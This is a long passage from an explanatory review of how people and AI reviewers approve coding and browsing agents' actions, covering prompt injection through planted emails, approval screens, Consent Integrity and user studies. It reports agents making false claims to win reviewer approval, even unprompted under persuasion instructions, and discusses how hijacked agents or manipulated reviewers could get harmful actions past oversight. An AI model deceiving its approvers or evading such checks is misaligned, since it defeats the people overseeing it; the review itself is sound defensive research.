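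A second comparison is weaker. When the agent had been told to deceive, overseers approved 43% of the runs that contained a false claim and 27% of those that didn't. The researchers didn't control which runs contained a false claim, so other differences between the runs could explain some of the gap. In the code reviews, the gap was smaller, at 48% against 44%.

Smith and colleagues also estimated that the false claims themselves raised approval by about 42 points, using the instruction as a source of variation that the agents hadn't chosen. This method assumes that the instruction affects approval only by producing false claims, but approvals also rose in runs without false claims. Correcting for that lowers the estimate to about 36 points.

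Overseers were much better at resisting threats. When they rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time. A threat is visible in the message, but a false statement may look true until someone checks it.

People don't normally instruct a coding agent to deceive its reviewer, but false claims also appeared in 57% of the runs in which the researchers told agents to persuade and forbade them to make anything up, compared with 3.5% of the runs without an instruction. An agent trying hard to win approval may therefore mislead a reviewer even if nobody wants it to. That supports Anthropic's decision to remove the agent's prose, though the size of the effect could be quite different for a reviewer that reads a record instead of conversing with the agent.

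Repeated attempts are also a concern in deployed products. If an agent made three different harmful attempts and auto mode had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one, and blocked agents often switch to a safer approach. Still, the risk explains why both companies limit how many times an agent can be refused before the software stops it.

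### Whether the reviewer can be manipulated too

Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another is circular. If planted text can hijack the agent, the same kind of text may be able to hijack the reviewer, which would then need a reviewer of its own. They doubt that restricting what the reviewer reads and decides is enough, citing evidence that even models trained as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data. In their view, a restricted reviewer may suit narrow, structured decisions but not open-ended ones, and the most important security decisions tend to be open-ended.

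They also point out that none of the 21 commercial systems they surveyed in April 2026 relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That argument no longer holds up well, because Anthropic has made such a check the default in Claude Code. But wide use doesn't make a reviewer hard to manipulate, so the circularity objection needs a separate answer.

Using one AI to check another is arguably circular only if the attacker's text reaches the reviewer. In Anthropic's auto mode, an attacker has to hijack the agent with planted text and also get it to issue a tool call that looks acceptable to a model that never read that text. Untrusted content still has to be screened, and Anthropic uses a separate probe for that. If the probe misses an attack, the reviewer still hasn't read the planted text.

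This leaves an attacker fewer ways to influence the reviewer, but some remain. A hijacked agent still writes the tool call and its arguments, which the reviewer has to read. The user's messages can also contain an outsider's words, such as a supplier's email pasted into the conversation. Auto-review gives an attacker more ways to influence the reviewer because its reviewer reads tool outputs and the agent's updates.

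Restricting the inputs works best when a harmful action is clearly different from what the user requested, as in the invoice example. Suppose instead that the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, and a planted email had changed the supplier's account number. The reviewer would see a payment the user had requested, but would have no way to tell whether the account was the supplier's. To catch the change, someone would have to compare the account number in the tool call with one from a source the attacker couldn't edit.

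## Whether the approver sees the action or the agent's description of it

To make that comparison, the approver has to see the account number in the tool call itself. If the approval request shows only "Pay the supplier's invoice", the approver never sees the changed number. They are approving the agent's description of the payment, which may not match the payment the agent makes.

### Assurances that nobody asked for

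An approver who asks an agent "Is this safe?" knows that the agent wrote the answer and can discount it. A summary inside an approval request is easier to mistake for a neutral label from the software. But if the agent wrote the summary, it has the same weakness, because whatever manipulated the agent into the action may also have shaped the wording.

An agent's summary of its action usually doesn't call the action safe. But a line like "Confirm payment details with supplier" works as an assurance because it makes the action sound like a routine part of the task. An approver who has resolved never to rely on the agent's word may still rely on it by approving the action on the basis of that line.

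An unrequested summary is also less likely to contain a warning. An agent may express doubt when it has to answer a question, but it has little room to do so in a one-line label. If every approval request comes with a label, the approver learns nothing from the fact that one is present.

Security researchers have shown that the text an approver sees can misrepresent the action. Weng reports that the vendors the researchers informed considered this outside their threat models.

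### What current approval screens show

Approval requests in Claude Code and Codex usually include the literal action as well as the agent's summary of it. In Anthropic's example of a Claude Code request, the description "Run the test suite" appears with the command, "npm test". Weng's statement that people approve a summary written by the agent is therefore too strong for these two tools.

Anthropic doesn't say there who writes the description. But in auto mode, the software removes these descriptions, along with the rest of the agent's prose, before the AI reviewer sees the action. The human approver therefore seems to read text that Anthropic deliberately withholds from the AI reviewer.

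Codex sends its approval requests to the program the user works in, such as a code editor, which displays them. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a request to run a command can include the command, the folder it will run in and a reason, but all three are optional. Just before the request, Codex sends a separate message with the pending command and folder, so the program can display them even if the request omits them. For file edits, that message contains the proposed changes as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions.

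For network access requests, however, Codex gives the editor the destination host and protocol, and OpenAI warns developers not to assume that the command will be a meaningful preview. One approval can also allow several waiting connections to the same destination.

| Part of the request | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: command | The literal tool call |
| Claude Code: description | Apparently the agent |
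| Codex: command and folder | The literal tool call |
| Codex: file changes | The proposed edits |
| Codex: network host and protocol | The connection awaiting approval |
| Codex: reason | Sometimes the model, sometimes the software |

Browsing agents may show the approver less of the action. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Verifiable Action Card* that current confirmations describe an action in words that the model wrote or that the software copied from labels on the web page. An attacker can influence both the model's words and the labels.

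Even a literal command can reveal very little. "npm test" runs whatever the project's settings file defines as its test, so an approver can read the command carefully and still not know what it will do. Claude Code has some protection against hard-to-read commands. It requires approval for any command its software can't fully interpret, even one that seems only to read files, and it offers "don't ask again" only when the screen can show everything that choice would allow.

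### What you see is what you sign

Cryptographers have dealt with the same problem in digital signatures. Software computes a signature from the bits of a document and the signer's secret key. The signature shows that someone used that key on those exact bits, but the signer has only seen a picture of the document on a screen. If the picture and the bits differ, the signature is still valid, even though the signer never read what was signed.

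Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* explains that this principle requires the text on the signer's screen to be authentic and a tampered document to be impossible to sign.

In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) an "intrinsically wrong" phrase, because a signer sees only one of several possible representations of the bits. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) add in *Robust WYSIWYS* that it is extremely difficult to establish whether an ordinary computer has been tampered with, so signing on one is untrustworthy in principle. Their method applies directly only to plain text in basic characters. Documents with richer formatting would first need a specially defined layout language,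 presumably because two programs are less likely to display the same bits differently when the format is simple.

A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency account and displays transactions on its own screen. According to Ledger's *Clear-signing*, a secure chip in the device decodes the transaction, the screen shows a summary, and the device signs the original bytes. Malware can alter what a phone or computer displays, but Ledger says it can't alter this screen, because the secure chip controls it.

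The method fails when the device can't decode a transaction, because the user then sees unreadable data and has to sign blind. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) notes that such a user is essentially trusting the computer to have sent a legitimate transaction. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 after altering what its signers saw. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) attributes billions in losses, including Bybit's, partly to blind signing.

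Wallet makers now ask for help from the developers of smart contracts, the programs that many cryptocurrency transactions call. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* explains that the developers publish a file translating each of a contract's functions into plain-language fields such as recipient and amount. The wallet fetches this file from an open registry, which the Ethereum Foundation took over in May 2026, and uses it to write the summary. If a contract has no file, Ledger devices use blind signing instead.

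Ledger considers two easier solutions inadequate. A wallet could simulate the transaction and show the result, but a legitimate transfer to another blockchain would look like a total loss. It could also show the decoded function call, but that doesn't establish the call's purpose, and a malicious contract can come with a deceptive definition of its functions.

### Consent Integrity

Weng adapts the principle to agents under the name Consent Integrity. A system has this property if every consequential action meets four conditions:

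1. Truthful rendering. A trusted mediator, a program outside the agent that observes the real action, works out what to show the approver from the action alone and ignores the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness. The display includes the facts about the action that matter for security, such as where data is going, whether the action reads passwords or runs downloaded code, and whether it deletes anything permanently.
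3. A trusted path. The approver sees the request and answers it through a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer itself.
4. Binding. The approval applies only to the exact action on display, and no other action can run under it.

No program can decode every possible action, so Weng treats the second condition as an ideal and sets a more modest goal for real systems. The mediator must flag any action it can't classify for the approver. It may mark an action as not fully explained, but it must never present a dangerous one as harmless.

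In the invoice example, the mediator would sit between the agent and the mail system and build the approval request from the tool call. The user would then see an email, the recipient's address and the attachment. The phrase "the supplier's verification service" came from the agent, so the mediator would leave it out or label it as untrusted.

To satisfy the second condition, the mediator would also have to show that the address is outside the company and that the attachment contains customer records. It would need to open the file to check its contents, because the agent could have chosen the file's name. The request might then appear on the user's phone, where the agent can't change the screen or press the button. If the recipient or attachment changed after the user approved, the mail system would refuse to send the message.

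The user still wouldn't know whether the supplier runs a verification service, but could refuse anyway if the company never sends customer lists to suppliers. If the planted email had instead changed the account number on a payment, the user would see the number the payment would use and could compare it with the one in an old contract.

Consent Integrity also limits the attacker. An attacker can influence the action and its description separately when a hijacked agent writes the request, but when the mediator writes it, the attacker has to find a harmful action that looks acceptable even when described accurately. Sending a customer list to a stranger probably wouldn't look acceptable, but paying the right sum to the wrong account does, because most people can't recognize a supplier's account number.

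### How agents differ from wallets

According to Weng, the problem is harder for agents than for wallets because the attacker may control the component that writes the display, and the raw action may be hard to interpret.

A hardware wallet's screen and secure chip are in a separate device, so the user can rely on them even if the computer is infected. An agent that writes its own approval text has no such separate component, so anyone who hijacks the agent also influences what the approver reads. Someone has to add a mediator that never depends on the agent for its facts. Weng assumes that outsiders can't inspect or modify a commercial agent's internals, so the mediator can observe only what the agent tries to do, such as running a command, contacting a server or writing a file.

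These low-level events are often hard to translate into consequences a person would care about. Weng contrasts them with wallet transactions, which are supposed to make sense after light decoding. Blind signing persists, which suggests that wallets have more of this problem than Weng allows. Still, a smart contract has a limited set of functions that its developers can describe in advance, while nobody could describe in advance everything an agent might type on a command line.

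The gap should be narrower for tools with clearly named inputs. A tool for sending email has separate fields for the recipient, the text and the attachments, so a mediator can read them directly. The invoice request is much more like a wallet transaction than a shell command.

### The prototype

Weng's prototype handles the harder case of shell commands in about 500 lines of Python. It analyzes each command, writes what the approver sees, and ties each approval to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the action changes. If a command runs a script, the prototype also reads the script. It records where files came from, so if the agent downloads a file and later runs it, the approver sees that the action runs code from the internet. The prototype asks for approval if it finds a specific danger or can't inspect the action, and lets everything else run.

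Weng tested it on two collections that other people had compiled. GTFOBins catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The tldr-pages project supplied 28,798 examples of normal use, covering 6,503 tools.

| Prototype's response | Catalogued abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Names a specific danger | 30.5% | About 9% |
| Marks the command as impossible to inspect | 59.5% | 87.0% |
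| Lets it run without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The 10.0% are 133 abuses that the approver would never have heard about. A few were trivial, such as creating an empty folder, and most of the rest involved writing files to places that the prototype classified as low-risk.

In the table, responses naming a specific danger were more than three times as common among the abuses as among the normal commands, so they are a useful warning. "Impossible to inspect" was more common among the normal commands, so on these figures it gives the approver no reason for extra suspicion. It mostly means that the prototype reached no judgment about the command.

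This comparison is rough because the two collections cover different programs. The abuses involve ordinary Unix tools, while the normal commands include thousands of tools that few people use. A developer who runs the same few common tools would probably see far fewer than 87% of their commands marked as impossible to inspect. Some of the normal commands also justified a prompt because they deleted files or used administrator rights.

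Weng also wrote 22 test cases in which the agent's text misdescribed a harmful action. The prototype explained the real action in 17 of them and marked the other five as impossible to inspect, while an approver who trusted the agent's text would have approved all 22. But Weng designed the prototype and these cases together. An earlier version also let nothing harmful through on Weng's own cases, yet missed common abuses of trusted programs, so the 10.0% from the outside collection is the better guide.

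### Why fewer misses mean more prompts

Both the 10.0% and the 87.0% depend on the prototype's trust list, which contains programs that it allows to run without a prompt unless it detects a danger. All 133 abuses that got through used a program on the list. Most of the normal commands that the prototype couldn't inspect were in that category only because their programs weren't on the list.

Suppose a program missing from the list accounts for 2% of the normal commands and 1% of the abuses. If Weng added it, the share of normal commands marked impossible to inspect would fall from 87% to about 85%. But if the prototype recognized none of the program's abuses, the share of abuses getting through would rise from 10% to about 11%. Removing a program would have the opposite effects. With an empty list, almost no abuse would get through, but the approver would have to judge nearly every command,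 usually with no explanation from the mediator.

A better analyzer can reduce the misses without a shorter list. When Weng improved the prototype's detection of writes to sensitive locations and attempts to read passwords, among other changes, the share of abuses getting through fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng doubts that a mediator can avoid the trade-off if it only examines commands before they run. It might have to watch what programs do as they run, for example by monitoring their requests to the operating system.

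### What Weng assumed

Weng built the analysis, the display text and the binding check, but only specified the rest of the design. For the prototype, Weng assumes that the agent can act only through the mediator. If the agent in the invoice example could also reach a mail server directly, it could send the customer list without producing an approval request. The prototype refused all three attempts to substitute a different action after approval, but this result depends on the same assumption.

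Weng also assumed the trusted path, which may be hard to provide when a coding agent shares a terminal window with its own approval requests. Weng considers a separate channel stronger.

The test used a simple program in place of a commercial agent and involved no people. Consent Integrity therefore promises an accurate display but doesn't guarantee that the approver will understand it.

### A working version for browsers

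In September 2026, Irshad and colleagues introduced the Verifiable Action Card, which appears when a browsing agent is about to do something like send a message or make a payment. Trusted code reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the browser is about to submit. The browser shows them in its own interface, outside the web page, and the default choice is to refuse. When the browser submits the form, the code checks that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved.

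The card shows a warning of elevated risk if an outside recipient or an amount doesn't appear in the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information. Fixed rules trigger the warning without using a model, so planted text can't manipulate a model into withholding it.

The benchmark contained 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Irshad and colleagues tested five older models on it, but used only part of it for three of them.

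| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A program acted as the approver. With the card, it refused every action that carried a warning of elevated risk. The 0% therefore means that the card's checks flagged every attack, but a hurried person might have approved some of them despite the warning. With the ordinary confirmation, the program refused only if the description mentioned an alarming action that the user hadn't requested. Real people might do better or worse than that rule, so the 72% is uncertain too.

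The card also never blocked a legitimate task, but the choice of tasks made this easier. In each legitimate task, either the form had no outside recipient or the user had supplied the recipient and amount in the instruction. With an invoice payment, the account number and amount come from the supplier's invoice instead. Under the card's rules, a genuine payment would trigger the same warning as a diverted one, and the simulated approver would have refused both. A real user would have to look up the account number to tell them apart.

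### Harm spread over several steps

Even an accurate display of an action can omit the earlier steps that make it unsafe. Suppose the user has told the agent never to share customer data, and the agent has already merged customer records into the payments spreadsheet. If the mediator checks only the current tool call and the file's name, it will accurately report that the agent is about to email the payments spreadsheet to the supplier. The user could approve without realizing that the email would share customer data.

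*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen for such cases. The screen would show the user's original restriction word for word and the exact action as a monitor recorded it. It would also describe the combined effect of that action and the relevant earlier steps in a single statement, with links to the records behind each claim, and show where evidence is missing.

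In the invoice case, the statement might read, "This email would send customer records to an address outside the company." Software could produce it by tracking which files the customer records had passed through. If a language model wrote it after reading the mailbox, the planted email could influence it too, and the user would have to open the linked records to check the statement.

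## How well people judge an action for themselves

An approver who distrusts the agent's assurance has to judge the action for themselves, and they can misjudge it even when the display is accurate. In the invoice example, the approver might not notice that the address is outside the company. They might notice the address but not understand that the spreadsheet contains customer records. Or they might understand both and still make the wrong decision, perhaps because they assume that a colleague has agreed to the action.

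These failures need different remedies. A warning can help an approver notice something, and a clearer display can help them understand it, but they can't learn from either whether the company wants its supplier to have the list.

### Where people's checks break down

Few experiments follow a person's check from beginning to end. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did so with 36 people who used a coding agent for short programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The participants were judging finished code, not approval requests, but the results show where their checks of 71 such defects went wrong:

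| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. Most of them checked the agent's work, but often in generic ways, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, they had the evidence but misread it.

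Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide than confidence, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers resolved 57.1% of the defects and beginners resolved 16.7%, but these groups contained only seven and six people, respectively.

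### Compromised agents in HAT-Lab

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice that someone has turned their agent against them. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, with nine tasks such as choosing a job candidate, answering email and preparing a medical report. Each of the 303 participants did three tasks, and the agent was compromised in all three.

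Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

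Far fewer participants could say what was wrong. They correctly described the attack in 2.7% of cases with the weakest warning and 17.2% with the strongest. The interrupting alert worked best where the output was easy to check. It raised the rate of noticing from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task.

Technical professionals noticed something slightly less often than other participants under every warning. With the weakest warning, the rates were 6.8% and 9.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the work and trust how the agent produces it. But the gaps are small enough to be chance, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that skill helped people find defects in code. Expertise probably helps an approver more when they are already looking for a problem.

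Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward if they had seen one of the two stronger warnings. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and one technical professional said the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety".

The paper gives inconsistent group sizes. The method description lists 101, 103 and 99 people in the three groups, but the results list 183, 60 and 60. The overall noticing rate of 14.1% fits only the second set. If those sizes are correct, the results for each stronger warning come from 60 people rather than about 100, and it is less clear that the groups were comparable.

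HAT-Lab also didn't use approval requests, which at least direct attention to the right moment. Participants judged an agent's work while trying to finish a task, and nobody asked them whether a specific action should go ahead. Because every task contained an attack, the study can't show how often people would have reported something unusual about an honest agent.

### Dangerous commands among routine ones

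Anthropic tested approval requests directly in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a reviewer decides, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

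Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode stopped alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as more arrive. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

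Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The conditions were also unfavorable to human approvers. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment built for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose. Someone working on their own project would have more reason to care and would know more about what a command might destroy.

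The test also didn't require that kind of knowledge, because anyone who noticed and understood a clearly dangerous command should have refused it, whatever the project was for. The study therefore mainly measures attention, and it provides little evidence about whether people can judge an action that is dangerous only given what the user wants.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, but Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Suppose approvers refuse 3% of safe requests and 13.6% of harmful ones. If 2% of all requests are harmful, about 1.8% of the approved ones will be, so asking such an approver is only slightly safer than approving everything.

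### When approvers expect threats

People do much better when they are looking for danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from Scale X's browser game, in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats.

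Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine, while Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The commands and the people were different, so whether people expected danger can't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that many people who approve a dangerous command in the middle of other work would have recognized it if they had been looking for one.

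Players had more trouble with commands that take some interpretation. They missed 35.0% of those that tried to access things outside the task, such as stored passwords. They did worst with harmful commands that run one of the project's own scripts, approving 52.5% of them even though the game displayed the script's contents in the log just above the request.

Some of the most vigilant players also blocked many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players refused to let the agent delete old build files 45% of the time, although this is a routine step.

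Some commands had no right answer. Players split almost evenly over a request to read the file that configures the user's command line. Some developers keep passwords in that file and others don't, so only the owner of the machine could say whether the request was dangerous.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, a far higher share than an approver would see at work. Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence that alertness fades quickly when nothing goes wrong. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, but the result is relevant to everyday approval, where almost all tasks are correct.

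### Approval in everyday work

Users with a 97% approval rate could still be reading every request, since a careful approver would approve even more if 99% of requests were safe. How often users choose to skip the checks is better evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

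*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Approvers also seem to treat requests for approval as less important than the agent's finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer who reads every line of code may therefore still approve a command that leaks a password, because the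 leak wouldn't show up in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approving actions either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the survey can't establish what caused the difference, but the results give little support to the idea that telling approvers about prompt injection will make them careful.

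Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A rejection may only mean that the user wants a different approach, so this doesn't show that people are 13 times better at spotting danger in plans. But users see a plan before the work starts, and they are well placed to judge whether the agent has understood the task.

Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey described a similar pattern. When asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

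### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model rated how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

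This comparison usefully draws on people's own projects, but users chose their own settings, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic also looked only at flagged sessions. If its systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages will differ even if the amount of harm doesn't.

Manual approval also lets some actions run without a person considering them. Nearly half of active command-line users had saved rules that in practice allow almost any command to run without a request, and auto mode sets such rules aside. Some of the harm under manual approval may therefore have come from actions that nobody was asked about. The comparison can help a company choose between the two permission systems as people use them, but it doesn't measure the quality of human judgment alone.

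### What only the user knows

Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable despite such results, because the central question in agent security is whether an action matches what the user wants, and only the user can answer it. A model has to infer the answer from a request that is usually imprecise, while a user can state it directly, for instance with a rule that the agent may read only one folder. Software can then enforce that rule without interpreting anything. They also argue that better models will still need the user's input, because they won't have information the user never gave them.

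In a survey of 21 agent products, 16 let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules. This shows that companies find human control useful, but not that it catches harmful actions. A company might ask for approval because the feature is easy to build or because it shifts responsibility to the user.

Wang and colleagues describe current users as "OK-button machines" who face dozens of approval requests in a single task. They want designers to ask people fewer and better questions, as browser makers did when they redesigned security warnings that almost everyone ignored.

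Their argument is about the information approvers have, and it is compatible with Anthropic's data, which show that approvers often don't use that information or don't look closely enough for it to matter. Knowing what they wanted couldn't help the testers in Anthropic's test, because the dangerous commands would have been wrong in almost any project. The ambiguous server requests on which auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions would be a fairer test of that advantage, but nobody seems to have given them to the people who wrote the original requests.

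It makes sense to ask approvers what they want and leave detecting dangerous commands mainly to software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found in interviews and a survey that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. Approvers can use what they know to answer "Should this supplier receive our customer list?", but a request to approve a long shell command mostly tests whether they are paying attention.

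### What more information achieves

Approvers decide better when the request includes more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the experiment behind the approval screen described earlier. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
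|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating their combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, approvers let through 7 of 30 harmful requests with or without that statement.

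If 2% of requests were harmful and approvers behaved as they did in this experiment, about 1.2% of the requests they approved after reading a short description would be harmful, compared with about 0.6% with the most informative screen. Real approvers would probably do worse, because the volunteers judged only 12 requests each, half of them harmful. The researchers also supplied correct statements of the combined effect, whereas a real monitor would sometimes be wrong.

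Seeing more detail about an agent's steps doesn't always help people judge its actions. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long records of those steps and felt overwhelmed by them. A new interface made the records easier to navigate, but it also made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

### Explanations and over-reliance

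An approver could also combine their own judgment with the agent's answer, discounting the answer as they see fit. That works only if people can tell good advice from bad. Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for following an AI's advice when it is wrong.

People have some ability to tell an AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones, but it is limited. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when participants disagreed with an AI's suggestion, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

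Explanations don't reliably improve people's judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that a written explanation raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But it found no sign that explanations affected people differently when the advice was wrong, so the explanations may just have made the AI more persuasive. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two leading answers did 17.4 percentage points better when the model was right, but showed no clear gain when it was wrong.

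The form of an AI assistant's help affects how well people judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and varied what an AI assistant showed them. They focused on sentences the assistant was unsure about. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, and people working without it were right 71.3% of the time.

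When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped people when the assistant was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. But as people became better at the task, this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them perform worse.

An explanation can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the source documents one click away. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information they had, but used them less often when the AI also gave a written explanation.

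This suggests that the supplier's email announcing a verification service would be more useful to an approver than the agent's statement that the service exists. But nobody had planted the sources in these experiments to deceive the participants. In the invoice example, the email may itself be the attack, so reading it carefully could make an approver more convinced of a false claim.

Nobody seems to have published the most relevant experiment, which would show people the same approval requests with and without the agent's assurance and compare how many harmful actions they approved. The closest is a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), where a program played an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it is visible. An accurate display of the action did not protect this approver unless the agent's explanation was removed. That result follows almost directly from how the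 program worked, and real people would presumably pay some attention to both the display and the explanation.

If approvers treat an agent's assurance as people treat other AI advice, it will persuade some of them to allow safe actions they would have refused, and others to allow harmful ones. Hiding the assurance would prevent both effects, but would also withhold facts that an honest agent had found. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research on a compromise, which is to show people the advice only after they have made an initial decision. People relied less on wrong advice when it was shown this way.

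## What an approver can rely on in place of the agent's word

An approver who distrusts the agent's judgment can still use its answer as a list of facts to check in other sources.

### Verdicts and checkable claims

An approver can accept "This is safe" only by trusting the agent's judgment, but can check a claim about one fact, such as "This address is in the supplier's contract." The approver can open the contract and look for the address, and the result won't depend on anything the agent has read.

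In the invoice example, the user asked "Is this safe?" Other questions would have produced claims to check:

| Question to the agent | Possible answer | Where the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Whose address is this? | The supplier's verification service | The contract, or a call to the phone number in it |
| Where did you find it? | In an email of June 3 | The mailbox, which shows only that the email exists |
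| What is in the attachment? | Customer names and payment dates | The spreadsheet itself |
| Which part of my request needs this? | The email asked for it | The user's own request |

Such a check can be much stronger evidence than the agent's assurance. Suppose the agent asks to pay an invoice, and there is a 20% chance that somebody has altered the account number. Suppose also that a genuine number matches the old contract only 90% of the time, because suppliers sometimes change banks, and that an altered number matches 1% of the time. With these invented figures, a match lowers the risk to about 0.3% and a mismatch raises it to about 71%. In the earlier example, which also started at 20%, the agent's assurance lowered the risk only to about 19%.

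The source must be one that neither the attacker nor the agent could have changed. If an outsider wrote the email of June 3 to deceive the agent, it may deceive the user as well. Documents that the agent supplies and records that it can edit may also mislead the user. Links are risky because, as OpenAI points out, many legitimate websites redirect visitors, so a link that starts on a trusted site can lead somewhere else. The user should find the source independently, through an old bookmark, a signed contract or a phone number already on file.

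Sometimes an approver has no source other than the agent to check a claim against. For example, they may have no practical way to confirm that nobody else uses a folder. The approver should then treat the agent's claim as unproven, as Zhu and Wang's permission system does.

### Whether the user asked for it

An approver can often tell without the agent's help whether they asked for an action, even when they can't tell whether it is harmful. In the invoice example, the user never asked the agent to send a customer list to anyone, so they can refuse without finding out who owns the address. If the agent had a good reason, refusing only causes a delay.

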